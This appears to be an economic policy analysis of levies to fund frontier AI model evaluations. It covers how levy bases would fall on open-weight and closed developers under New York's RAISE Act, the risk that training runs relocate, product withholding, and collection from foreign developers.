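Losses are a poor measure of whether these companies can pay. Anthropic has ample cash, and its losses reflect a decision to invest. A cap based on revenue would protect a small developer better. If New York split a $100 million levy equally among five developers but capped each share at 0.1 percent of revenue, one with $500 million in revenue would owe $500,000 instead of $20 million. The other four, if much larger, would each pay about $24.9 million to cover the difference.

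## How would a levy fall on open-weight developers?

The developer of an open-weight model can't count or bill for the copies that other people run. Its levy burden therefore depends on the levy base even more than that of a closed developer, which runs its model on machines it controls.

### How open-weight developers earn money

A developer that publishes a model's weights has little control over what people pay to use them. If it charged for downloads, one buyer could pass the file to everyone else. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that the cost of renting chips limits what any host can charge to run an open model. Developers can still use licenses to require some users to pay. Some open-weight licenses restrict use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Mistral, a French developer, has released some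 models free for research only and sold commercial licenses separately, but it can enforce those terms only against companies whose use it can see.

Most open-weight developers give the model away and sell something else. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, sell access to their models on machines they run, and compete with other companies that host the same models. These hosts are not perfect substitutes, because the same model can differ in quality, speed and availability between them, according to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026). Hosting also takes a lot of chips. Soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone.

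Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also hosts the models in its cloud, where it charges for dedicated deployments by capacity and time. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes this charge from a royalty on downloaded weights. Alibaba earns nothing if a customer runs Qwen elsewhere. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it has less need to sell hosting. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to use others' innovations in its products.

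Some of the money that funds open-weight developers comes from outside the AI business. DeepSeek is an affiliate of a hedge fund, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a share listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes Chinese policy as supporting computing power, data platforms and open-source communities. A levy on revenue doesn't apply to money from investors, because that money isn't revenue.

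### One open model under different levies

Suppose an open-weight specialist and a closed developer each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and people use 300 trillion tokens a year from each model. The closed developer sells all its tokens at $10 per million, for revenue of $3 billion. The specialist sells 50 trillion tokens at $1 per million, for revenue of $50 million. Rival hosts sell 150 trillion tokens of the open model, and companies generate the remaining 100 trillion on their own machines. The tenfold price gap matches the average that Demirer and colleagues found between open and closed models of similar ability.

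At the rates in this table, the closed developer owes $3 million on every base.

| Levy base | Rate | Specialist owes | Share of specialist's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.1 percent | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| Tokens the developer sells | 1 cent per million | $500,000 | 1% |
| Tokens anyone generates with the model | 1 cent per million | $3 million | 6% |
| Training compute | $1.5 million per 10^26 operations | $3 million | 6% |
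| Lump sum | $3 million per developer | $3 million | 6% |

The specialist would struggle to raise its prices to cover a levy on the tokens it sells, because rival hosts offer the same model and, under New York's act, owe nothing for hosting it. It could charge slightly more if customers trusted its service or were slow to compare prices, but it would probably bear most of the levy.

Although the $3 million levy looks large relative to the specialist's revenue, it would add only about 1 percent to the cost of the training run. At the earlier estimate of $140 million per 10^26 operations, the run would cost about $280 million, and investors or a parent company must already be paying most of that.

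Most of these levies also give the specialist no reason to keep its next model closed. It owes the same lump sum or compute levy whether or not it publishes the weights, and publishing tends to reduce what it owes on revenue or on tokens it sells. Only a levy on every token anyone generates with the model would penalize publication, and the specialist could not calculate what it owed.

### The same model inside a conglomerate

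Suppose a conglomerate with $100 billion in sales owns an identical model that also earns $50 million from hosting. In New York, the specialist would owe nothing, but the conglomerate would owe a share because of its group revenue. If the state divided a $100 million levy among liable groups in proportion to their revenue, and the others had combined revenue of $600 billion, the conglomerate would owe about $14 million, more than a quarter of what its model earns.

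This difference is easier to justify if a conglomerate gains from its model in ways that hosting income doesn't capture. Share prices offer some evidence that it does. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that do little besides AI, fell by 35 and 17 percent respectively. Alibaba and Tencent fell by about 1 percent each, and Xiaomi rose, though all three own large AI laboratories. Taboga argues that the conglomerates can still profit from AI through their clouds, devices and existing customers. Other news also moved share prices on those days, including a fall in semiconductor stocks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

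The table applies New York's two tests to four developers that have released open-weight models. Most of them disclose too little about their training compute for a firm answer.

| Developer | Main income | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates? | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations? | Likely to owe the levy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud | Yes | Unknown | Only if a model is large enough |
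| DeepSeek | Hosting, plus its hedge-fund affiliate | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably not yet |
| Mistral | Business contracts and subscriptions | Probably close | Probably not | Probably not yet |

Meta owes the levy whether or not it publishes its next model's weights. OpenAI and Google are in a similar position, because they sell closed models and also release smaller open ones, gpt-oss and Gemma. They wouldn't owe more under New York's levy when people ran the free models.

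DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was far below the compute threshold. Taboga cites an estimate of $5.6 million for training its base model. At the cost used above, that would buy only about 4 percent of the threshold amount. Later open models are much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but models of this kind usually use only a small part of them for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per training token. If Kimi K3 used 100 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, that would be about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Moonshot could then owe nothing for a model that ranked third on one broad index of AI ability when it came out.

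DeepSeek's liability could eventually depend on its hedge fund's returns, because the fund's revenue counts if the same people control both. A fund that managed $10 billion and charged 1 percent of assets plus 20 percent of profits would earn $500 million in a year when its investments returned 20 percent. A higher return would put DeepSeek over the revenue threshold the following year, even if it had sold no AI services. Mistral, whose annualized revenue was about $400 million in early 2026, is more likely to cross the threshold by selling AI.

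The act covers a foreign developer that only posts a model file online, because the text published by the New York State Senate defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". But the ban on deploying a model without paying puts less pressure on an open-weight developer than on a closed one, which would lose its New York customers if it stopped serving the state. If an open-weight developer withdrew its model, it would lose some hosting sales, while New Yorkers would keep using their copies.

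### Competition from free models

Open models outside the levy limit how much of it closed developers can pass on. Suppose hosts compete so hard that they sell an open model at its running cost of $1 per million tokens. A closed developer's better model costs $3 to run. The value customers place on the improvement is spread evenly from $0 to $16, and each buys the closed model only if the improvement is worth more to them than the price difference. The customer who values it most would pay up to $17, and the developer's most profitable price is halfway between that and its $3 cost, or $10.

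If only the closed developer owes a levy of $1 per million tokens, its best price rises to $10.50 and its profit falls by 14 percent. If the hosts of the open model owe $1 too, their price rises to $2 and the closed developer's best price rises to $11. The price difference stays at $9, so the closed developer keeps its customers and its margin. In this example, exempting open models halves the pass-through rate and shifts to the closed developer a burden that its customers would otherwise bear. The example assumes that nobody stops using AI when both prices rise. With a levy of 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the amounts would be a hundredth as large.

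How much this matters depends on how many customers see open models as a real alternative. Du reports that each major open-source release triggered measurable price cuts by closed competitors, though prices were already falling so quickly that some cuts would have followed soon anyway. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research showing that open models' share of one marketplace moves with their relative price and ability, as one would expect if customers compare open and closed models.

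Other evidence suggests that many customers don't switch even to save a lot of money. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, highlights Demirer and colleagues' finding that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent despite the tenfold price gap. That share leaves out copies that companies run privately, so it understates total use of open models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This comparison across models probably understates how sensitive customers are to price, because better models tend to cost more. A customer choosing between two equally good models might respond much more strongly to a price difference.

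The OpenRouter study also found that closed models dominate expensive, high-value work, while open ones handle large volumes of cheaper tasks. So a closed developer could probably pass on more of a levy to a bank using its best model than to a company translating product descriptions. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps use several models at once, which makes it easier to move the cheap tasks to another model without moving the difficult ones.

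The best open models may now compete for difficult work too, though at much higher prices than earlier open models. Kimi K3's list price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that was near the frontier at the time. Kimi K3 tends to use more tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on the OpenAI model. Taboga found that around Kimi K3's release, futures contracts tied to the two leading closed developers fell by 1.8 percent for Anthropic and 5 percent for OpenAI, much less than the shares of Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to take more business from other Chinese developers than from the American leaders, though trading in these futures may be too thin for their prices to be good evidence.

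### Copies on private machines

A levy on tokens is hard to collect when users run the model themselves. Under Irwin and colleagues' proposal for a token tax, cloud providers would check how many tokens a developer's models generated, using technical tests or typical figures for each kind of model, and tell the government how much tax is due. A company that downloaded an open model and ran it on its own servers would have no cloud provider to report its use. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and ask researchers to work on it.

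They suggest monitoring hardware instead. Governments could keep an international registry of advanced AI chips, and secure components inside the chips could confirm what the chips were doing. They add that a charge on operations instead of tokens would be easier to audit, but a developer that halved the computing needed for each answer would also halve its tax.

A chip registry would miss smaller models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many ordinary computers have. To count every token, officials would have to monitor personal computers, which would be very intrusive for such a small charge.

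The monitoring may also be less necessary. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a manufacturer that used a model to help design its products should arguably owe nothing, wherever the model ran. And an evaluation levy gives companies almost no reason to hide their use. A firm that spends $1 million a year on tokens would save $1,000 by avoiding a 0.1 percent levy, much less than the cost of buying and maintaining its own servers. A 10 percent tax would give it a far stronger reason to switch to its own servers.

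### Whether to exempt open models

Open models benefit people who never pay the developer. With an open model, a company can keep sensitive data on its own machines, adapt the model and decide when to change versions. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) ranks models by how closely they resemble public goods (goods that many people can share and that are hard to keep anyone from using). The open-weight models in the ranking, Llama and Qwen, took the top two places in more than 95 percent of the tests that varied how much each part of the index counted. The index shows that open models are easier to share, but it doesn't measure how much people gain from sharing them.

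Open weights also benefit researchers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that developers of closed models generally don't disclose enough for scientists to compare models reliably. Researchers can also examine what happens inside an open-weight model, and public projects in the United States and Europe let them do this for free. Safety researchers use the same access, so open-weight developers help others do some of the work that a levy would fund.

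New York's law exempts some research but not open weights. The exemption covers Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It doesn't cover a university elsewhere that trains a frontier model and publishes it for New Yorkers to use. If that university had more than $500 million in revenue, it would owe the levy on the same terms as a company. No university seems likely to pay for such a large training run soon, but the legislature could easily extend the exemption to nonprofit research in other states.

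The case against exempting open models is that they cost as much to evaluate as closed ones, and perhaps more. An open-weight developer can't restrict fine-tuning or watch for misuse after release, as a closed developer can, so evaluators have to consider what people could make the model do as well as what it does already. Before publishing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI tested what might happen if someone fine-tuned it for harmful purposes.

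Evaluators also get only one chance to stop a dangerous open-weight release, because the developer can't recall copies or repair them for everyone, as a closed developer can. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The committee warned that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterward. This is a strong reason to test open models before release, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

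The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some free and open-source models, but not the most capable ones, from preparing certain technical documents. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or if the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model also doesn't qualify if its license forbids commercial use or requires companies with very large numbers of users to get permission. Meta's Llama license requires such permission. New York's compute threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a New York exemption that copied the EU's would cover almost no open models.

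A blanket exemption would also be easy to abuse. A company with billions in AI sales could publish its model's weights under a restrictive license and still earn nearly all its money from hosting. Lawmakers could tie the exemption to the license and to sales, as the EU does, but they would then have to decide how much hosting or support a developer could sell before losing the exemption.

A levy on AI revenue avoids most of these problems without an exemption. In the earlier example, the specialist would owe $50,000, too little to be much of a barrier to publishing a model. A developer that gave its model away and sold nothing would owe nothing. If testing the specialist's model cost $1 million, closed developers would pay most of the bill for evaluating a competitor. They would have some reason to object, but the alternatives would be to leave the model untested or charge its developer 2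 percent of its revenue. The state could reduce the subsidy by charging hosts as well. Rival hosts earn $150 million from the open model in the example, so a 0.1 percent levy would collect $150,000 from them. Because they compete closely and would all owe the levy, they would probably pass most of it on to their customers.

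## Could a levy push training runs to other jurisdictions?

Developers can also respond to a levy by moving. Whether a move saves them money depends on the levy's nexus, the connection to a jurisdiction that makes a firm liable. A developer can avoid a levy on training in a territory by training elsewhere, but it can avoid a levy on sales only by giving up its customers there.

### What makes a developer liable

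| What triggers the charge | Example | What the developer must move or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the territory | No enacted evaluation levy | Training runs |
| Using electricity in data centers there | A Virginia tax | Training, inference or both |
| Having a headquarters there | Britain's bank levy before 2021, for banks' foreign business | Headquarters |
| Selling there | Digital services taxes | Customers there |
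| Developing, deploying or operating a model there | New York's RAISE Act | All three activities |
| Operating in US interstate or foreign commerce | FRONTIER Act | All business with Americans |

The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that trains in Texas and sells to one New York bank is therefore liable. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, developers must file a disclosure statement listing their principal place of business and, separately, any offices in New York, so the legislature clearly expected out-of-state companies to file.

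A developer would have to stop all three activities to escape the levy. That could mean moving people as well as chips, because researchers in Manhattan who design a model arguably develop it "in part" in New York even if the chips are in another state. The act does not reduce a developer's share if it moves only some of its work out, so a partial move probably saves nothing.

California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), though the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply outside California. New York's RAISE Act has such a limit, and MultiState suggests this could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states.

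The federal bill reaches further, because the U.S. House text defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, and sets no condition on where the training happens. An American company that trained in Norway and sold to Americans would owe the registration fee, and so would a Chinese company with American customers, if they met the size tests.

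Neither the New York levy nor the federal fee gives a developer a reason to move training if it keeps selling to the same people. The risk of relocation comes from charges on computing itself. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the jurisdiction with the lowest rates or move their computing abroad. They also report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

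### Whether one training run would move

If a state charged for training within its borders, a developer would save money by moving a run elsewhere only if the levy avoided were greater than the added cost of power, chips, networking, staff and delay.

At the earlier rate of $2 per chip-hour, a training run that costs $1 billion uses 500 million chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 208,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs about 290 megawatts and the run uses 700 million kilowatt-hours.

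The table compares a training run moved at short notice with one planned for another site from the start. The premiums and delays are assumptions.

| Added cost | Assumption | Moved at short notice | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour | $14 million | $14 million |
| Chips | 5 percent more to rent at short notice | $50 million | None |
| Networking | Copying the data and setting up links | $1 million | $1 million |
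| Staff | Extra engineers and travel | $10 million | $10 million |
| Delay | Two weeks, at $19 million a week | $38 million | None |
| Total | | $113 million | $25 million |

A small evaluation levy of $1.5 million per 10^26 operations, the rate used in the earlier comparison of open and closed developers, would come to about $11 million. That is too little to justify moving the run, even if the developer had time to plan. A charge of 5 percent of the computing cost would be $50 million, enough to justify a move with time to plan. At short notice, the charge would have to exceed 11 percent to justify a move.

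The cost of delay is the most uncertain entry. The $19 million a week assumes a new model that earns $1 billion, as in the earlier example. For a leading developer whose model earned ten times as much, a two-week delay would cost about $385 million, far more than any of these charges. Moving the data is easy, since forty trillion tokens of text take up about 160 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits a second can copy in under four hours.

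A developer with data centers in several states might avoid a levy on training without moving any equipment. It could train in a state that doesn't charge and use its chips in the state that does to answer customers' requests. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centers, starting with sites in Texas and New York. If New York charged only for training, Anthropic could train in Texas and run finished models in New York. The swap would waste some of the expensive networking that training clusters need, but if it cost less than $11 million per run, even a small levy on training could raise little money.

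A charge would affect where a developer builds its next data center more than where it does its next training run. Renting 208,000 chips for a year costs about $3.65 billion, so a 5 percent charge would add about $182 million a year. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs a site of that size about $26 million a year. The charge would cost as much as a 7-cent increase in the price of a kilowatt-hour, which is more than the full price many US industrial customers pay. A 1 percent charge would cost as much as an increase of about 1.4 cents, which a developer might accept to get power a few months sooner.

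### Where developers train

Most of the computing power for frontier training is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the US had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only a small part of the world's total because many owners keep their clusters secret.

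The largest American sites are mostly far from the companies' offices. OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, xAI built its clusters around Memphis, Tennessee, and Amazon built one in Indiana for Anthropic. Developers chose these places largely because they could get land and electricity quickly. In 2024, xAI set up its first Memphis cluster in a former appliance factory in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time.

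Power prices alone could keep large training runs out of California. Industrial customers there pay roughly three times as much for electricity as those in Texas, a gap of more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That gap would add more than $70 million to the cost of the $1 billion run, which exceeds the 5 percent charge. A California levy on training would collect little, because developers already have a good reason to train elsewhere.

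Chip export controls limit developers' ability to move training runs abroad. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and large sales to some other countries also need its approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. If each chip is two and a half times as fast as the one in the calculation above, 35,000 of them would take about eight months to finish the $1 billion run, instead of 100 days. A government that controls chip exports could also refuse to license exports to data centers meant to avoid its levy.

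China may soon limit developers' ability to move AI technology abroad. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a developer deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when it gives foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer might therefore need permission to move a restricted model to Singapore to escape a Chinese levy, but it could keep selling to Singaporeans from servers in China. Technology already released as open source would be exempt.

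### Evidence from data centers, carbon prices and banks

More than 30 US states exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment, which is often 5 to 8 percent. The waived tax is closely comparable to a levy of several percent on compute, since chips are most of the cost of an AI data center.

Estimates of how much these exemptions affect companies' decisions differ greatly. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that 90 percent of the investment by data center companies that received the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Bartik's review of research on business incentives in general, *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), concluded that they typically change the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the firms that receive them.

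Both could be right. Data centers employ few people and need few local suppliers, so they can be built in more places than a car factory can. Their operators also replace the servers every few years, and an exemption saves them tax each time. But Virginia and Ohio both have exemptions, so a company choosing between them may decide mainly on other grounds. In that case, the exemption looks decisive only because every competing state offers one.

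Washington State provides a clearer example. The state decided around the end of 2007 that data centers didn't qualify for a manufacturing exemption, which exposed them to sales tax of about 8 percent. In 2009 Microsoft told customers that it was moving applications on Azure, its new cloud service, out of its data center in the state because of a change in local tax laws. It moved them to other sites it already had, including one in Texas, much like the swap between training and inference described above. Washington restored an exemption in 2010, and Microsoft resumed expansion there.

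Carbon prices can cause the same problem, which economists call leakage, when production moves to places without the charge and total emissions fall by less than expected. Most studies of the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, found little leakage. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of it in trade between 2004 and 2011. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) compared emissions inside and outside Europe at more than 1,000 companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that firms were shifting emissions out of Europe.

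This is less reassuring than it seems, because carbon prices were low for much of that time and the EU gave free permits to industries it thought might leave. Factories are also hard to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* that the cost of pollution rules affected US imports much more in industries that could relocate easily.

Electricity is probably a better comparison for computing, because customers receive both through cables. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants, covers New York and several other northeastern states. *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that after the scheme began, coal plants in those states produced less power, while gas plants in nearby states outside it produced more. Utilities bought power from plants across the border, so nobody had to move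 a power station. A developer could switch between data centers in the same way.

Britain's bank levy was a test of whether a charge could lead companies to move their headquarters. When it began in 2011, British banks paid on their worldwide liabilities above an allowance, while foreign banks paid only on their British operations. A bank with a large business in Asia could therefore reduce its bill by moving its headquarters out of Britain, even if its operations in Asia stayed the same.

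HSBC, which earned most of its profit in Asia, paid about $1.1 billion under the levy in 2014. In April 2015, after the government had raised the rate repeatedly, the bank said it would review where to base its headquarters. That July the government said it would cut the main rate from 0.21 percent to 0.10 percent by 2021 and then charge British banks only on their domestic balance sheets. It also introduced an 8 percent surcharge on banks' profits above £25 million. In February 2016 HSBC's board decided to stay in London.

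The order of events suggests that the review influenced the government and that the redesign influenced HSBC, but the bank had other reasons to stay. Moving would have been expensive, and Hong Kong, the main alternative, carried its own political risks. HSBC also had reason to publicize its review, since the possibility of leaving gave it bargaining power whether or not it meant to go. The redesign moved part of the burden to firms that couldn't leave, because the surcharge applied to smaller domestic banks, some of which had paid little or nothing under the levy.

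An AI levy would create the same problem if it charged domestic developers on worldwide revenue and foreign ones only on local sales. New York's act avoids this by counting worldwide revenue toward its threshold for every developer, wherever it is headquartered. Companies can also move profits on paper. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology firms already reduce their taxes by transferring ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Such transfers can reduce what a company owes under a tax on profits, but not under a levy on sales to customers in a given place.

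### What happened in California

Before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, opponents predicted that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. In August, OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill applied to any covered company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters was. He was right about which companies the bill covered, but a company can still leave out of frustration or to put pressure on legislators.

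The veto left the prediction untested. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect on January 1, 2026. It is a partial test because its duties are much lighter and it includes no levy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California. xAI became part of SpaceX, a Texas company, in February 2026, but Elon Musk, who runs both, attributed the merger to plans to put data centers in orbit.

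The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of the attorney general's review of the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The episode suggests that a dispute over who controls a company could make it far more likely to leave a state than a disclosure law would.

One year without departures is modest evidence that SB 53 doesn't drive companies away, but little evidence about how they would respond to a heavy levy. The companies' researchers live around San Francisco and could easily change employers if their company moved to Austin. That discourages companies from moving their headquarters out of California, but not from moving training runs out of a state that hosts only data centers.

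### Withholding products

A developer that can't avoid a levy by moving can still refuse to sell in the jurisdiction that charges it. It would gain from this only if the levy exceeded its pre-levy profit there.

In New York, whether a developer would do better to leave depends on how the state divides the levy. Suppose a developer makes 4 percent of its sales in the state and keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar. With $80 billion in revenue, it earns $640 million a year from New York, far more than its share of a $100 million levy. With $600 million in revenue, it earns only $4.8 million. If five developers split the levy equally, each would owe $20 million, and the smaller developer would do better to leave. If the state divided the levy by revenue, the smaller developer would owe about $600,000 and stay. If the levy were only $10 million, an equal share would be $2 million, and the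 smaller developer would stay under either method.

The British government's main argument against a testing law is that developers might withhold their products. On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the country could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said independent testing before release should not be legally required and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying that the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law.

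Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. But the models' British customers are within it. The government seems to accept part of this argument. In October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

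Reynolds's argument is stronger for a testing law than for a levy, because a test can delay a release or reveal something the developer would rather keep private, while a small charge does neither. Large American technology firms have kept selling in Britain despite its digital services tax.

Britain's early access to unreleased models is more vulnerable. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could cause the institute to lose that access. A developer could stop cooperating without losing any British sales, so it could threaten to do so even over a levy much too small to make it leave the market.

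The EU has experienced several delays, none of which involved a levy.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a launch in 180 countries and territories | Privacy regulators' questions |
| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, after Meta paused its plans in June 2024 | Use of Europeans' posts for training |
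| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in March 2025, five months after the US | Competition rules on sharing features with rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, nearly three months after the US | OpenAI gave no specific reason |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | License excluded developers based in the EU in September 2024 | Unpredictable regulation, according to Meta |

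Most of these products arrived within a year. The companies may have exaggerated the legal obstacles to build opposition to the rules, and some would have launched in the US first anyway. But a delay of several months is long in this industry.

Companies have also withdrawn products over compulsory payments, though for news rather than AI. Google closed its news service in Spain in December 2014 because a new law required it to pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 after the law changed. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 instead of paying under a similar law. Google agreed with the Canadian government to pay publishers C$100 million a year and kept showing news.

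Meta said that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their feeds, so the company lost little by removing it. Google's search engine would have been much worse without news. A frontier developer would find it even harder to give up its main model, but it might withhold a minor product that earned almost nothing, such as a free chatbot, if a levy charged for every token.

### Collecting from developers abroad

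A levy on sales works only if officials can collect it from companies with no office in the territory. Governments already do this with ordinary sales taxes. The EU has required foreign sellers of digital services to collect value-added tax from European consumers since 2003. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the US Supreme Court let states require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax. The South Dakota law in that case applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 or more transactions a year in the state.

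New York can easily enforce its levy against a California company, which has American bank accounts and many New York customers. A Chinese developer that sells access from servers in China and has no American assets could ignore the bill and the $1,000 daily penalty. The state could try to stop local companies from buying the model or ask app stores to remove it, but the act doesn't require them to comply. The Chinese developer would then have lower costs than the developers that paid.

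Irwin and colleagues propose reports from cloud providers, but these wouldn't help with a model that runs entirely on foreign servers. Officials could instead make business customers report and pay the charge on services they buy from abroad, as many countries do for value-added tax. A bank that regulators inspect regularly would probably comply, while a student with a foreign chatbot account probably wouldn't.

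A developer's home government can also obstruct collection. Canada canceled its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues discuss the risk that leading AI countries could veto token taxes in the same way. A small fee for testing is less provocative than a 3 percent tax for general revenue, but a foreign government that charged it mainly to American companies could still face retaliation.

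Several critics of AI taxes say that charging domestic providers would send business abroad. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), a summary of the debate, quotes the defense-technology founder Palmer Luckey as saying that a proposed token tax would tax American companies and make foreign models more attractive. The writer David Friedman argued that American businesses would increasingly buy from providers outside the US to avoid the tax.

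The objection is sound for a tax on inference on domestic servers. Sending a request from New York to Ireland and back adds less than a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds to generate. If providers in both countries charged $10 per million tokens, a 10 percent tax on American servers could raise the American price by up to $1. Many businesses would switch to save that much, though they would also have to consider security and privacy laws.

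A tax charged at the point of sale removes that advantage. If it applies to every sale to an American customer, the Irish provider owes the same $1 and the customer gains nothing by switching. Irwin and colleagues make this point about their token tax, which governments would collect where people use a model instead of where it runs. According to The AI Daily Brief, Brookings Institution researchers reach a similar conclusion and would build the charge into existing sales and value-added taxes. American providers would also owe nothing on sales to foreign customers, so the tax wouldn't make them less competitive abroad.

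How much this matters depends on the size of the charge. Mallory McMorrow, then a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a token tax of a fraction of a cent per token. At a tenth of a cent, the tax would be $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times the $10 price in the example, and businesses would try hard to buy from a provider that didn't pay it. An evaluation levy of 0.1 percent would add only a cent to the same $10, too little to justify the work of switching to a foreign provider.
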